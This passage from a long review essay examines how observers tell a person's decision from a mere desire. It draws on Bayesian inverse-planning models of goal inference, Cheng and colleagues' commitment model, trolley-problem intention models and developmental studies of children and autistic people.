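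The hardest alternative to exclude is that choosing something makes people want it more. If heading for a restaurant increased its appeal by more than being two steps closer would, an agent with only desires would keep going after the push. The dot game fits this idea quite well, since players chose the older dot less often the farther away it was, as if being older earned it a small bonus. Sinhababu could accept all of this, since he allows desires to change in strength without new information. He could also say that players who carried on had not reconsidered. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence against an agent that recalculates everything at each step, but Sinhababu never claimed that people are like that.

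Cheng and colleagues briefly describe findings from two other research groups on how people keep to a goal. Holton and colleagues (2024) found that commitment narrows attention to features relevant to the current goal, so people spend less effort on the alternatives. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) found that people tend to persist because of the progress they have already made and don't constantly re-evaluate what lies ahead. Both findings suggest that people pay less attention to other options once they are pursuing one, as Bratman would expect. But neither shows that this requires a separate mental state, and persistence based on past progress is close to the sunk-cost bias.

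Another limitation is that these experiments compare people with a program, whereas an observer like Lisa needs to distinguish a man who has decided from one who wants the same thing just as much but hasn't decided. Nobody asked the players at the moment of the push whether they had made up their minds.

The crossroads come closest to the comparison Lisa needs, assuming that players had usually decided after four steps and usually hadn't at the start. Online players chose the path to a single destination 64 percent of the time after four steps and 34 percent at the start, and students did so 86 and 43 percent of the time. In both groups, players were about twice as likely to close off the alternative when they had had time to decide. If Lisa had thought it 36 percent likely that Brian had decided, a sign that was twice as likely if he had decided as if he hadn't would raise this to about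 53 percent.

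## Probabilistic models of the observer

When the jeweller told her about the deposit, Lisa had to guess how likely Brian was to pay one if he had decided, and how likely if he hadn't. Some psychologists build models that calculate these probabilities from an account of how a sensible agent plans. The observer asks which goals would make the agent's actions sensible, which the psychologists call inverse planning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sets out the method and compares its results with the judgements of people who watched a dot move through a maze.

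### From actions back to goals

In their opening example, a woman walking down the street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or dropped off a letter and set out on her next errand, or she may just be erratic.

To choose between such explanations, the observer first lists the goals the agent could have and gives each one a probability. These probabilities, called the prior, reflect what she believes before the agent moves.

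She then works out how probable each action would be if the agent had a given goal. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision process for this, as Cheng and colleagues did for the desire-driven agent in the restaurant game. Every step costs the agent something until it arrives, so the best move is the one with the lowest total cost from there to the goal. The agent usually makes good moves but not always:

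P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is the negative of its expected total cost. The noise parameter β again sets how reliable the agent is. When β is zero, the agent moves at random, and when β is very high, it almost never makes a mistake.

Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose Brian is standing in the middle of a street with a jeweller at the left end and a pub at the right, and Lisa thinks he is equally likely to be heading for either. If he is going to the jeweller, a step to the right makes his whole walk two steps longer than a step to the left would. Let each step cost 1 and let β be 0.5. He will then step left with probability

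e¹ / (e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.73

if he is going to the jeweller, and with probability 0.27 if he is going to the pub. After one step to the left, Lisa should be 73 percent confident that he is going to the jeweller, and after two steps 88 percent. If β were 1, a single step would take her to 88 percent. She learns more from each step if she assumes that Brian walks carefully.

### How well the calculation matches people

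Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. In one, the agent keeps a single goal until it arrives. In another, it can change its goal along the way, and in a third it can make a stop before its final destination. They also tested a rule of thumb based only on the agent's latest move.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving towards one of three marked places. The researchers described the dot as an alien. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which place had been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions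 and the participants' average ratings.

| Version | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment matched people's ratings very closely. But the rule of thumb did almost as well in the first experiment, because an agent on a direct path is usually moving towards its goal. So a correlation of 0.97 in that experiment is not much evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning.

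A small group of animations provides better evidence. In these, the alien walked around a wall instead of taking a shortcut through a gap. Its latest moves then suited places A and B equally well, so by the rule of thumb the two were about equally likely. Participants thought A was nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien going to B would have used the gap. If the alien then stepped clearly towards B, they switched to B at once, a switch that the version with a fixed goal failed to predict.

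No single version of the model matched people's judgments best in every experiment. People seemed to allow for changes of goal in the first two experiments and for stops on the way in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose whatever kind of goal best explains everything they have seen. Their calculations support this, since in each experiment the version that matched people best also explained the aliens' paths best.

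These participants watched movement, while participants in most studies of wishing and deciding filled in verbs or rated stories. Their task was still much easier than Lisa's, because the instructions told them that the dot was an intelligent creature, and the possible goals were labeled on the screen in the first two experiments.

### No place for indecision

In all these versions, a goal is both what the agent wants and what it is pursuing, so an alien whose goal is A wants to be at A and is on its way there. The model can help Lisa judge whether Brian is walking to the jeweller or the pub, but it can't represent him wanting to buy a ring without having decided to.

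The model's output can hide this omission. If an observer gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, those numbers describe what the observer knows, though they can be misread as a sign that the alien is undecided. The alien may have been set on A from the start but not yet have reached the point where the two routes part.

The version with changing goals comes closer, since its goals can last for a while and then change. In the first experiment, the best match came from a setting of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that the agent never changes its goal and 1 means that it can have a new one after every step, so observers evidently expect some persistence. Even in this version, though, the agent drops one goal only by taking up another, so it is never without one.

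Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, criticize earlier models for blurring desires, intentions and goals together. In their example, Bob wants breakfast. He can satisfy this desire by cooking at home or by going to a café, and if he cooks he may have to buy coffee and milk first. Their model therefore builds desires out of simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". An intention is one particular sequence of goals that would satisfy the desire. The agent chooses among these sequences with probability

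P(intention) ∝ exp(U / τ)

where U is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of the sequence. A low τ means that the agent nearly always picks the best sequence. An observer who wants to know how well a desire explains some actions adds up all the intentions that could connect them:

P(actions | desire) = Σ P(actions | intention) × P(intention | desire)

Thirty-three people looked at 19 drawings of an agent's path and rated three possible desires for each. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92. A simpler version, which checked only whether the path satisfied the desire and gave more weight to desires with short descriptions, correlated at 0.80.

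This model separates wanting from intending. Bob can want tea or coffee and intend to get tea. But the formula for choosing an intention divides all the probability among complete sequences, so it gives none to the possibility that Bob wants breakfast but hasn't yet decided what to do. A modeller could add "no intention yet" as another option. Specifying how Bob behaves in that state would be harder, but without this an observer has nothing to compare his actions with.

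The model draws on *The naïve utility calculus*, in which Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that everyday psychology is based on the assumption that people choose goals and actions to get a large reward relative to the cost. They argue that even young children make this assumption. If Brian crosses the city in the rain to visit a jeweller, when there is a bakery and a bar on his own corner, an observer can infer that he values a ring highly. Like a costly signal, the trip is evidence of how much he wants the ring, not of whether he has decided to buy it.

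Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum present a later version of the model in *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*. This version explicitly distinguishes desires, goals and intentions, which lets it handle scenes with many objects. An intention is roughly the best order in which to visit several destinations, so an agent with an intention already has a plan. The model therefore again distinguishes what an agent wants from which plan it has, and does not represent an agent without a plan.

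### Aims and side effects

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, also set out to add intentions to models of belief and desire. They represent the agent's situation as an influence diagram, a chart of what the agent can do, what would follow, and how much each result is worth to her. The first step is to find the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected utility:

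σ* = arg max EU(σ)

The second step is to remove some foreseen results from the chart and find the best policy again. An intention is a smallest set of foreseen results whose removal would change the best policy.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a woman throws a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one man. If we remove the man's death from the chart, throwing the switch is still the best policy, so his death was a side effect. Without the five people, she would have had no reason to throw the switch, so she intended to save them. If the side track instead loops back towards the five and only the man's body stops the trolley, her plan depends on the trolley hitting him, so she intended the collision, though still not his death.

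An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can use Bayes' rule to infer her intention, her desires and the norms she follows, all from her action:

P(intention, desires, norms | action) ∝ P(action | intention) × P(intention | desires, norms) × P(desires, norms)

The researchers tested this with 100 people recruited online, who read about a man called Hank throwing the switch. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 different arrangements. Participants said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track, whether it was permissible, and which norm he probably believed in. They were most inclined to say he intended to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives on balance or when his brother was on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the answers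 at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three.

This is strong evidence about how people separate what an agent is after from what she puts up with. It would help Lisa see that Brian pays the deposit to get a ring, not to empty his bank account. But it doesn't help her with her own question, because in the model each set of desires and beliefs has a best policy, and the intention follows from that policy. The model can't represent a Hank who wants to save the five but is still making up his mind. If Lisa knew everything Brian wanted and believed, she could calculate what he intended, and he would have nothing left to decide.

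The model does handle intentions about the future. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch farther along would send the trolley onto an empty track. Throwing only the first switch would kill five people to save one, while throwing both would save everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect observers who see the agent throw the first switch to infer that the agent also intends to throw the second, though their experiment did not include this case. Lisa could reason in the same way about an odd purchase that makes sense only if a proposal will follow. However, she would be assuming that Brian has a plan and inferring only what it is.

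### An agent that watches itself

A model can represent indecision only if its agent behaves differently before and after it commits. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built such a model in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* to explain their grid experiments. They started from their idea that people act as if someone is watching even when they are alone.

The agent has two possible destinations, A and B. Before it commits, it plans as though its reward were the average of the two:

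r = (r_A + r_B) / 2

This is the desire-driven agent of the earlier experiments, with β set to 2.5.

As it moves, it also looks at its own path and infers where it seems to be going, just as an outside observer would:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(action at time t | state at time t, goal)

The symbol Π means that the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the actions it has taken so far. It then compares the results for the two destinations:

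Δ = |P(A) − P(B)|

If Δ is below a threshold, the agent remains uncommitted. Above the threshold, it commits to one destination, which it draws at random according to the two probabilities. The random draw allows it to change its mind later. Once committed, it counts only the reward for its chosen destination.

It also earns a bonus for entering states that make this choice obvious:

r_declare = P(next state | committed goal) / Σ P(next state | goal)

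The sum in the denominator runs over both destinations. To find how probable the next state is for a given goal, the agent considers each action it might take and allows for accidental drifts:

P(next state | goal) = Σ P(next state | action) × P(action | goal)

Its total reward is

r = r_goal + α × r_declare

where α sets how much it cares about being easy to read.

In an invented example, an agent at a crossroads has committed to destination A rather than B. One path leads only to A, and an equally short shared path leads to both. An agent going to A would take each path with probability 0.5. An agent going to B would take the shared path with probability 0.9 and the A-only path by mistake with probability 0.1. The declaration value is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, for the A-only path and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, for the shared path. With α at 5.5, the bonuses are about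 4.6 and 2.0, so the agent will usually take the A-only path, although it is no shorter.

Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.08 and an α of 5.5 because these values best matched the students' choices at the crossroads, which their 2023 paper also reports. The correlation between model and students was 0.98, which is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match five percentages, one for each distance to the crossroads.

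The staged push is a better test because the researchers did not adjust the model to fit it. With the same settings, the committed agent went back to its first destination in 90 percent of runs, and the desire-driven agent in 55 percent. Among the students, 19 out of 20 had gone back. The model therefore links two results that could have had separate explanations, though the evidence is only 20 runs of each program.

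A threshold of Δ = 0.08 is surprisingly low, because it lets the agent commit when its path makes A 54 percent likely and B 46 percent. Few onlookers would say that someone who leans so slightly towards A has decided on it. Because of the random draw, the agent would also commit to B in 46 percent of such cases.

The model agent also decides in an unusual order. It sets out first, notices where it appears to be heading, and then commits to that destination. The woman in Malle and Knobe's example thinks about chocolate and decides to go to the shop before she sets out. The model's order suits a game in which the two restaurants are equally good and there is nothing to think about, but it doesn't fit Brian's case, since he could decide to propose while sitting in a chair.

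Cheng and colleagues offer two reasons why people might act for an imagined onlooker. Making their goal plain may remove temptations, and it helps a group if each member's goal is easy to infer. They note that their equations closely resemble models of teachers who choose examples to make a lesson clear.

### What people could read from the paths

If committed agents try to be easy to read, observers should find it easier to guess where they are going. The researchers tested this with 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group watched paths taken by human players, another watched paths from the commitment model, and the third watched paths from the desire-driven program. Each participant saw 50 of these paths, mixed with 25 on random maps to keep participants from noticing a pattern in the crossroads. The display froze after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 steps, and participants guessed which of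 the two destinations the agent was heading for and rated their confidence.

The groups differed most at step 8, about halfway along. Average confidence in the destination the agent eventually reached was 0.73 for human paths, 0.75 for the commitment model and 0.66 for the desire-driven program. The difference between human paths and the commitment model could easily have been due to chance, but both were reliably above the desire-driven program. A Bayesian observer program produced the same pattern with more extreme probabilities. The researchers think this may be because the observer program, unlike people, remembers every step.

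These results support the claim that human paths are easier to read than those of an agent that only maximizes its reward, but they don't show that people can see whether an agent has decided. Participants had to choose which destination the agent was heading for each time, and nobody asked them whether it was heading for either.

On the desire-driven paths, the program may have had no destination yet at step 8, because it was still weighing both rewards at every move. Its "true" destination is just where it later ended up. A participant who was only 66 percent confident may therefore have understood the agent quite well. If the study had offered a third answer, "it hasn't decided", it could have tested whether people recognize an undecided agent. The model already gives the probability of each move before and after commitment, which is what a Bayesian observer would need.

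### Two farmers picking berries

*Inferring Joint Commitment from Observed Coordination* (2026) does ask observers about commitment itself. Across two experiments, 785 people watched two farmers harvest berries on a grid and judged how committed the farmers were to each other. Its Bayesian model predicts that observers will rely on interdependence, meaning that both farmers must take part to avoid a worse outcome, and on repetition, meaning how often the two have already coordinated successfully. Both cues strengthened people's judgements that the farmers were committed.

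Interdependence is plausible evidence of commitment, because a farmer who would lose out if the other left is less likely to take that risk with someone who might leave. If each farmer could do just as well alone, the two might work side by side without any understanding between them. Repetition is more ambiguous, because two farmers who find cooperation worthwhile today will probably find it worthwhile tomorrow, even without a commitment.

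The question also differs somewhat from Lisa's, because participants judged the farmers' commitment to each other, not whether either farmer had decided on an action. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich asked something closer to Lisa's question in four earlier experiments, reported in *Observing Joint Action*. Participants watched videos in which two people's contributions to a task were either independent or tightly linked, and judged whether the two would persist and for how long. These judgments measure expected persistence, which is one part of being settled on a course of action.

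### Pushing an agent off course

An observer can also use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a single agent has committed. Imagine an agent that has started towards one of two equally good destinations. A push then moves it to a point equally far from both. Suppose a committed agent resumes its course with probability 0.9 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they are close to how often Cheng and colleagues' two programs resumed their course.

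If the observer starts from even odds and the agent resumes its course, the probability that it is committed becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

One push is weak evidence, since an uncommitted agent goes back half the time by luck. If the agent resumes its course after each of three pushes, the probability is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

A single failure to resume is stronger evidence than a single resumption. A committed agent changes course after a push with probability 0.1 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.5, so a change of course favours the uncommitted agent by five to one. If the agent resumed its course three times and then switched after a fourth push, the observer's probability that it is committed would fall back to about 0.54.

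The calculation assumes that each push is an independent test. An uncommitted agent might make up its mind after the first push, and the observer would then be measuring a commitment that the test produced. A person who notices the pushes might also carry on out of stubbornness.

A more serious problem is that the calculation compares only two kinds of agent. A third kind might have committed to nothing but prefer the first destination. It too might resume its course with probability 0.9, because after each push it compares the destinations again and reaches the same answer. If the observer begins by treating all three kinds as equally likely, seeing the agent resume its course after each of three pushes raises the probability of commitment from 0.33 to only 0.46. These observations nearly rule out the indifferent agent, but they don't help her distinguish between the other two, so the probability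 of commitment can't rise above 0.5 however many pushes she observes.

She could try pushes that make the first destination worse. If the third agent would walk up to two extra steps for its preference, it should usually turn round when the push adds five. A committed agent should be more likely to carry on. But Bratman's sensible planner also reconsiders when circumstances change enough, so a very large push may make both agents turn round. The test works best with pushes of intermediate size, and the observer can't know what sizes those are unless she already has some idea of how strong the preference is.

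### When different minds act alike

The pushed agents are an example of a general limit that statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Different combinations of desires, beliefs and ways of planning can produce exactly the same behaviour, and an observer cannot tell such combinations apart by watching for longer.

In the formula for choosing actions, the probability of an action depends on its value multiplied by β, which represents how reliably the agent picks the best action. If an agent cared twice as much about every reward and cost but had half the β, the product would be the same, and so would her behavior. An observer therefore can't tell from her actions alone whether she has strong desires and plans carelessly or has weak desires and plans carefully.

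An agent's beliefs can also explain its behavior. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer the beliefs and desires of simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. If a pedestrian stops going to a place he often visited, the network can therefore treat this as a sign that he believes it has closed. A real person might instead have grown tired of the place.

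Doering and colleagues note that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Their network could learn the right combination because the simulation supplied the true beliefs and desires during training. They don't claim it could have recovered these from behaviour alone. They also use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably, so each pedestrian has a destination from the outset and the network never encounters an undecided one.

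Observers cope with this limit partly through their priors. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, because an observer can always add another stop to account for another bend in the path. Bayes' rule counteracts this if complicated goals start with a lower probability. A man who takes a slightly odd route home once was probably just going home. If he passes the same shop from several starting points, the better explanation is that he meant to go there. In the third maze experiment, people's predictions followed this pattern.

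A prior can't so easily settle whether an agent has made a decision or only has a strong desire, because neither is obviously the simpler explanation. An observer who shares Sinhababu's view will think it simpler to do without a separate state of intention, while one who agrees with Bratman will think it simpler to assume a single decision than a desire that happens to grow whenever something gets in its way. These two observers could watch Brian pay a second deposit, agree on every measurement, and still disagree about whether he has decided.

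## When children learn to tell the two apart

Adults have some notion that a decision differs from a wish. Young children may lack it, but this is hard to test because people usually intend to do what they want to do. For example, a boy who sees his sister reaching for a biscuit can tell what she is trying to get just by working out what she wants.

Children understand wanting early. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds correctly predicted what characters would do from their simple desires. In 1980, Thomas Shultz and colleagues argued that three- and four-year-olds also understand intending. In their experiment, children reached for an object while looking through lenses that shifted their view, and touched the wrong one. Even the youngest said they hadn't meant to. But Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998),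 in *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism*, point out that a child could say this just by comparing what she wanted with what she got.

A well-known experiment with infants has the same problem. In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because a hand slipped off. When the infants got the dumbbell, they pulled it apart instead of copying the slip, and they did so as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. They evidently understood something about the adult beyond the movements. But Williams and Happé (2010) argue in *Representing intentions in self and other* that the infants may have understood only what the adult wanted to happen.

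Broekhof, Ketelaar and colleagues (2015), in *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, used a similar task and defend it. They accept that it may partly reflect an understanding of desire, but argue that finishing another person's action undoubtedly shows an understanding of intention, since desires are fulfilled whereas intentions are carried out. This difference seems to help the critics more, because only the adult could carry out the adult's intention. An infant who pulls the dumbbell apart brings about the result the adult wanted, as we would expect of an infant who had noticed only the desire.

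Proft, Schünemann and Rakoczy (2019), in *Children's understanding of the aspectuality of intentions*, suggest that infants have a single, general concept of a pro attitude. This concept lets them recognize that someone is pursuing a goal and tell a deliberate act from an accident, but not tell desires from intentions.

### Prizes won by luck

An experimenter can separate a child's wish from her decision by letting her get what she wanted without doing what she meant to do, or the reverse. Phillips and her co-authors did this with a game in which children fired a toy gun at six coloured cans, some of which held sweets or raisins. Before each shot the child chose a colour, and the experimenter put a card of that colour in front of her as a reminder. The experimenter secretly controlled which can fell. After the child opened the fallen can, the experimenter asked which of two colours she had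 meant to shoot.

Each child saw each of the game's four possible outcomes four times. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of four for 23 four-year-olds and 23 five-year-olds. Guessing would give an average of two.

| Outcome | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen can fell, prize | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| Chosen can fell, no prize | 2.83 | 3.74 |
| Another can fell, prize | 3.35 | 3.78 |
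| Another can fell, no prize | 3.43 | 3.96 |

If four-year-olds confused intending with wanting, they should have struggled both when they hit the can they had chosen and found it empty, and when they hit the wrong can and won a prize. They had special difficulty only in the first case, when they tended to say that they had meant to shoot the other colour. They made about as many errors when they hit the wrong can and won a prize as when they hit it and won nothing. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some children named the other colour because they hoped the experimenter would give them that can. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a child could find the answer by looking at the card that showed the chosen colour.

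Schult (2002) found nearly the opposite pattern. *Can unpredicted outcomes be intended?* (Liao, Li and Deák, 2011) describes the experiment. Children aged three to five threw beanbags at coloured buckets, one of which contained a picture that won a prize, and said beforehand which bucket they were aiming for. If they hit the wrong bucket and won anyway, three-year-olds and some four-year-olds claimed to have been aiming for it. Very few five-year-olds made mistakes. Children of all three ages answered correctly if they hit their bucket and won, or missed it and won nothing.

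Liao and her co-authors see a flaw in this game. A child who sometimes misses all the buckets may be trying to hit any bucket at all, as well as the one she named. If so, she is partly right when she says that she tried to hit the one she hit.

Their own games therefore needed no skill. In one, a child dropped a ball into one of two holes to open the door below it, hoping to find a sticker. After several normal rounds, a secret passage sent the ball to the other door. In the other game, a hidden magnet pulled a toy puppy into the wrong room. The first experiment had 65 children in China, aged four and five, and the second had 61, aged four to six. When the wrong door or room held the sticker, the experimenter asked which one the child had tried for. The average number of correct answers over the two games, where guessing would give one, was:

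| Age | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Five | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Six | not tested | 1.63 |

The four-year-olds were wrong more often than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing. But their errors may not have been specific to intentions. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked which door or room the children had *thought* the ball or puppy would go to. Four-year-olds averaged 0.35 on this question and five-year-olds 0.37, so most of them claimed to have expected a swerve they could not have foreseen. They may have had trouble recalling any state of mind that events had contradicted, or they may have named the place with the sticker regardless of the question.

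Liao and colleagues think that children, like adults, tend to take credit for good results. This would explain why children made more errors with lucky prizes than with empty doors in the first experiment. In the second experiment, however, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Feinfield and colleagues (1999) used no prizes. They told children stories about a character who intends one thing but prefers another, so a child who names what the character likes gives the wrong answer. *The development of commitment* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites the study as showing that four-year-olds no longer confuse intention with desire, while Liao and colleagues cite it, along with the shooting and beanbag games, as evidence that children tell the two apart at four and a half or five.

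### Marrying Jocasta

Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, but he did not intend to marry his mother, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. Whether someone intends an act depends on how he would describe it. Philosophers call this aspectuality.

Children seem to learn very late that what a person means to do depends on what that person knows. In a study by Kamawar and Olson (2011), a character returns some keys to a police officer without knowing that the officer is Cathy's dad. Most children under eight said that the character meant to give the keys to Cathy's dad.

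Hannes Rakoczy's group in Göttingen suspected that the story was too wordy and gave children little reason to care about the answer. Proft and her colleagues replaced it with a game in which a child and a puppet each chose toy animals for a farm. Afterwards, in a second game, a machine revealed that every animal was also either a "Blicket", which made the players lose a sticker, or a "Zicket", which didn't. The experimenter then asked whether the child, or the puppet, had intentionally chosen a Blicket or a Zicket. Other children learned about the second game before they chose.

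Overall, five- and six-year-olds correctly said that a player who didn't know about Blickets or Zickets hadn't intentionally chosen one. In a simpler version, 20 four-year-olds correctly said that the players hadn't known, but answered the question about intention no better than chance.

The lower age of five applies mainly to children's judgements of themselves. When five-year-olds judged the puppet, they were not reliably better than chance for either kind of animal, and six-year-olds were reliably better only for Blickets. A child also has a motive to deny having chosen a losing animal on purpose. So this experiment is weaker evidence about how five-year-olds judge other people.

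Schünemann, Proft and Rakoczy (2021), in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Subjectivity of Intentions*, made the agent mistaken and not just ignorant. In one of their stories, somebody moves a second toy into a box while a character is away, so she still believes the box holds only one. She takes the box to play with the first toy. The researchers asked whether she also intentionally took the second, and all 24 adults who answered said no. They put the question to 185 children. With another 79, they first asked where the character believed the second toy was and corrected any wrong answers. The table shows how many children were right all four times.

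| Age | Unaided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 18% | not tested |
| Four | 15% | 33% |
| Five | 15% | 22% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
| Seven | 65% | 75% |
| Eight | 82% | not tested |
| Nine | 76% | not tested |

As a group, children did better than chance from the age of eight without help and from six with it.

The question might still have misled them. "Did she intend to take the second toy?" can mean "Did she intend to take the thing that was in fact the second toy?", to which the answer is arguably yes. *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions* (Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues, 2025) removed the ambiguity. In its stories, a little pirate wants a coin and doesn't see someone move it from one island to another. A storm comes up, and he ends up on one of the islands. Children said whether he had gone there himself or the wind had driven him. If he lands where the coin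 now is, the right answer is the wind, because he would have steered for the other island. Across two preregistered studies with 246 children aged four to seven, children became proficient only at about five or six, much as in earlier work.

In these experiments, children reached a full understanding of intention somewhere between the ages of five and eight. This doesn't show that they take that long to tell intentions from desires, because desires also depend on how the agent describes the action. Oedipus didn't know that Jocasta was his mother, so he neither intended nor wanted to marry his mother. A child who had only the concept of wanting could answer correctly by saying that the pirate wanted to go where he thought the coin was.

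### Wanting to and not wanting to

A person who turns down a biscuit she wants acts in a way that her desire alone would not predict. Choe, Keil and Bloom (2005) tested whether children can recognize this kind of conflict. *Preschool-aged children recognize ambivalence* (Rostad and Pexman, 2015) describes both of the experiments by Choe and colleagues.

In the first, people aged four and up watched a film of an actor who wanted something, such as a biscuit, but hesitated and glanced at it longingly. When asked to explain what they had seen, only adults mentioned a conflict. In the second, a narrator described the actor's expressions in still pictures from the film, and viewers picked one of three thought bubbles: she wants to eat the biscuits, she doesn't, or she both does and doesn't. Seven-year-olds now chose the third bubble more often than chance, but even adults did so only 65 percent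 of the time, which suggests that reading a conflict from someone's face is hard at any age.

Children do better when the story spells out both desires. In a later study that Rostad and Pexman describe, David wants to ride his bicycle because he likes going fast downhill, but he also doesn't want to because he hurt his knee last time. Thirteen percent of four-year-olds, 52 percent of five-year-olds and 83 percent of six-year-olds chose the correct thought bubble, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

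Rostad and Pexman simplified the task again. They had 20 children aged four and 20 aged five put pictures of what a puppet wanted and didn't want into its thought bubble. Most five-year-olds got the conflicting desires right. Eight of the four-year-olds got all of them right and ten got none right.

However, David has two desires and makes no decision, so a child can understand him without knowing what it means to make up one's mind. Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016) asked a more relevant question, whether people can freely choose to act against their desires or hold back from acting on them. They compared the answers of 67 Chinese children aged four and six with those of American children. In both countries, older children thought people had more choice, although the Chinese children thought people had less choice about holding back than the American children did. Someone who thinks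 a person can choose not to do what she wants must have some idea of choosing that goes beyond wanting.

### Keeping to their own goals

Children might need to make firm decisions themselves before they can recognize them in others. Zhai and her co-authors had 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds play the dot-eating game in which adults had preferred the older dot to the new one.

Six-year-olds went to the older dot 56.6 percent of the time, about as often as adults (56.5 percent). Five-year-olds went to it only 44.2 percent of the time, leaning towards the new dot instead. The researchers conclude that children learn to commit to a future goal around the age of six, later than they learn to understand intentions.

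That order is plausible, since five-year-olds did well in the shooting and beanbag games. But different children played each game, and a five-year-old might chase the new dot just because it is new. In Chu and Schulz's kitten task, which involves almost no planning, young children did stick with their first choice. The dot game may therefore show when children start to plan one step ahead rather than when they start to keep to a goal.

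Zhai and colleagues also measured how well the same children used an earlier cue to prepare for what came next, a skill known as proactive control. Children who did this more also tended to keep to the older dot more often, with a correlation of 0.40. This fits the idea that committing to a goal partly depends on controlling attention, though a correlation can't establish it.

Children seem to understand commitments to a partner much earlier. According to Winter and Tomasello (2024), three-year-olds protest when a partner breaks a joint commitment, often by saying what the partner ought to do. So a child may know at three that her friend has to finish a game they agreed to play, but not reliably keep to her own plans until about three years later. The friend's obligation comes from the agreement, so the child can hold her to it without judging whether the friend has privately decided to finish.

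### Conflicting results in autism

Phillips and her co-authors also gave the shooting game to 24 autistic people, whose average age was 13, and 24 people with learning disabilities who were similar in age and verbal ability. The two groups did equally well when the chosen can fell. When another can fell, the autistic group averaged 2.67 correct answers out of four if the can held a prize and 3.04 if it didn't. The other group averaged 3.88 and 3.96.

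Williams and Happé describe this as a confusion of desires with intentions. The scores don't really support this, because the autistic participants did worse whether or not they won a prize, and the prize made no reliable difference. They tended to say they had meant to hit whichever can they hit. They were holding that can when they answered, so some may have found it hard not to name it.

Russell and Hill (2001) did not replicate the result. They also tried a drawing task, in which a child adds a missing ear to a picture of a boy on a transparent sheet. The experimenter then separates two sheets to show that the child has actually drawn a handle on a teacup. Autistic children did worse than the comparison group only when the experimenter asked what they had meant to draw before asking what they had thought they were drawing. Russell and Hill saw nothing in their data that they would call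 an "autistic deficit".

Williams and Happé found three problems with this study. Some children had already seen a puppet fooled by the trick. In two of the four pairs of pictures, the intended and actual drawings were nearly the same (for example, smoke from a house and smoke from a boat). The comparison group also did unusually badly on a standard test of understanding false beliefs, so it may have been a poor basis for comparison.

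They fixed the first two problems and tested 34 autistic children and 30 comparison children, most of whom had learning disabilities. The autistic children did worse than the comparison children when asked what they had meant to draw, what another person had meant to draw, or what that person had thought she was drawing. They did about as well when asked what they themselves had thought they were drawing.

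The questions about the other person help distinguish two explanations that Phillips and her co-authors left open. Autistic people might keep a poor record of their own intentions, or they might have difficulty understanding anyone's intentions. Only the second explanation accounts for why they would also misjudge someone else.

Williams and Happé also tapped children's knees with a reflex hammer and asked whether they had meant to move their leg. Nobody wants or tries to have a reflex, so children can't answer by comparing a goal with a result. Fifteen of 22 autistic children correctly said no, compared with 21 of 22 in the comparison group. But only 17 of 32 typically developing young children answered correctly, so the mistake is not unique to autism.

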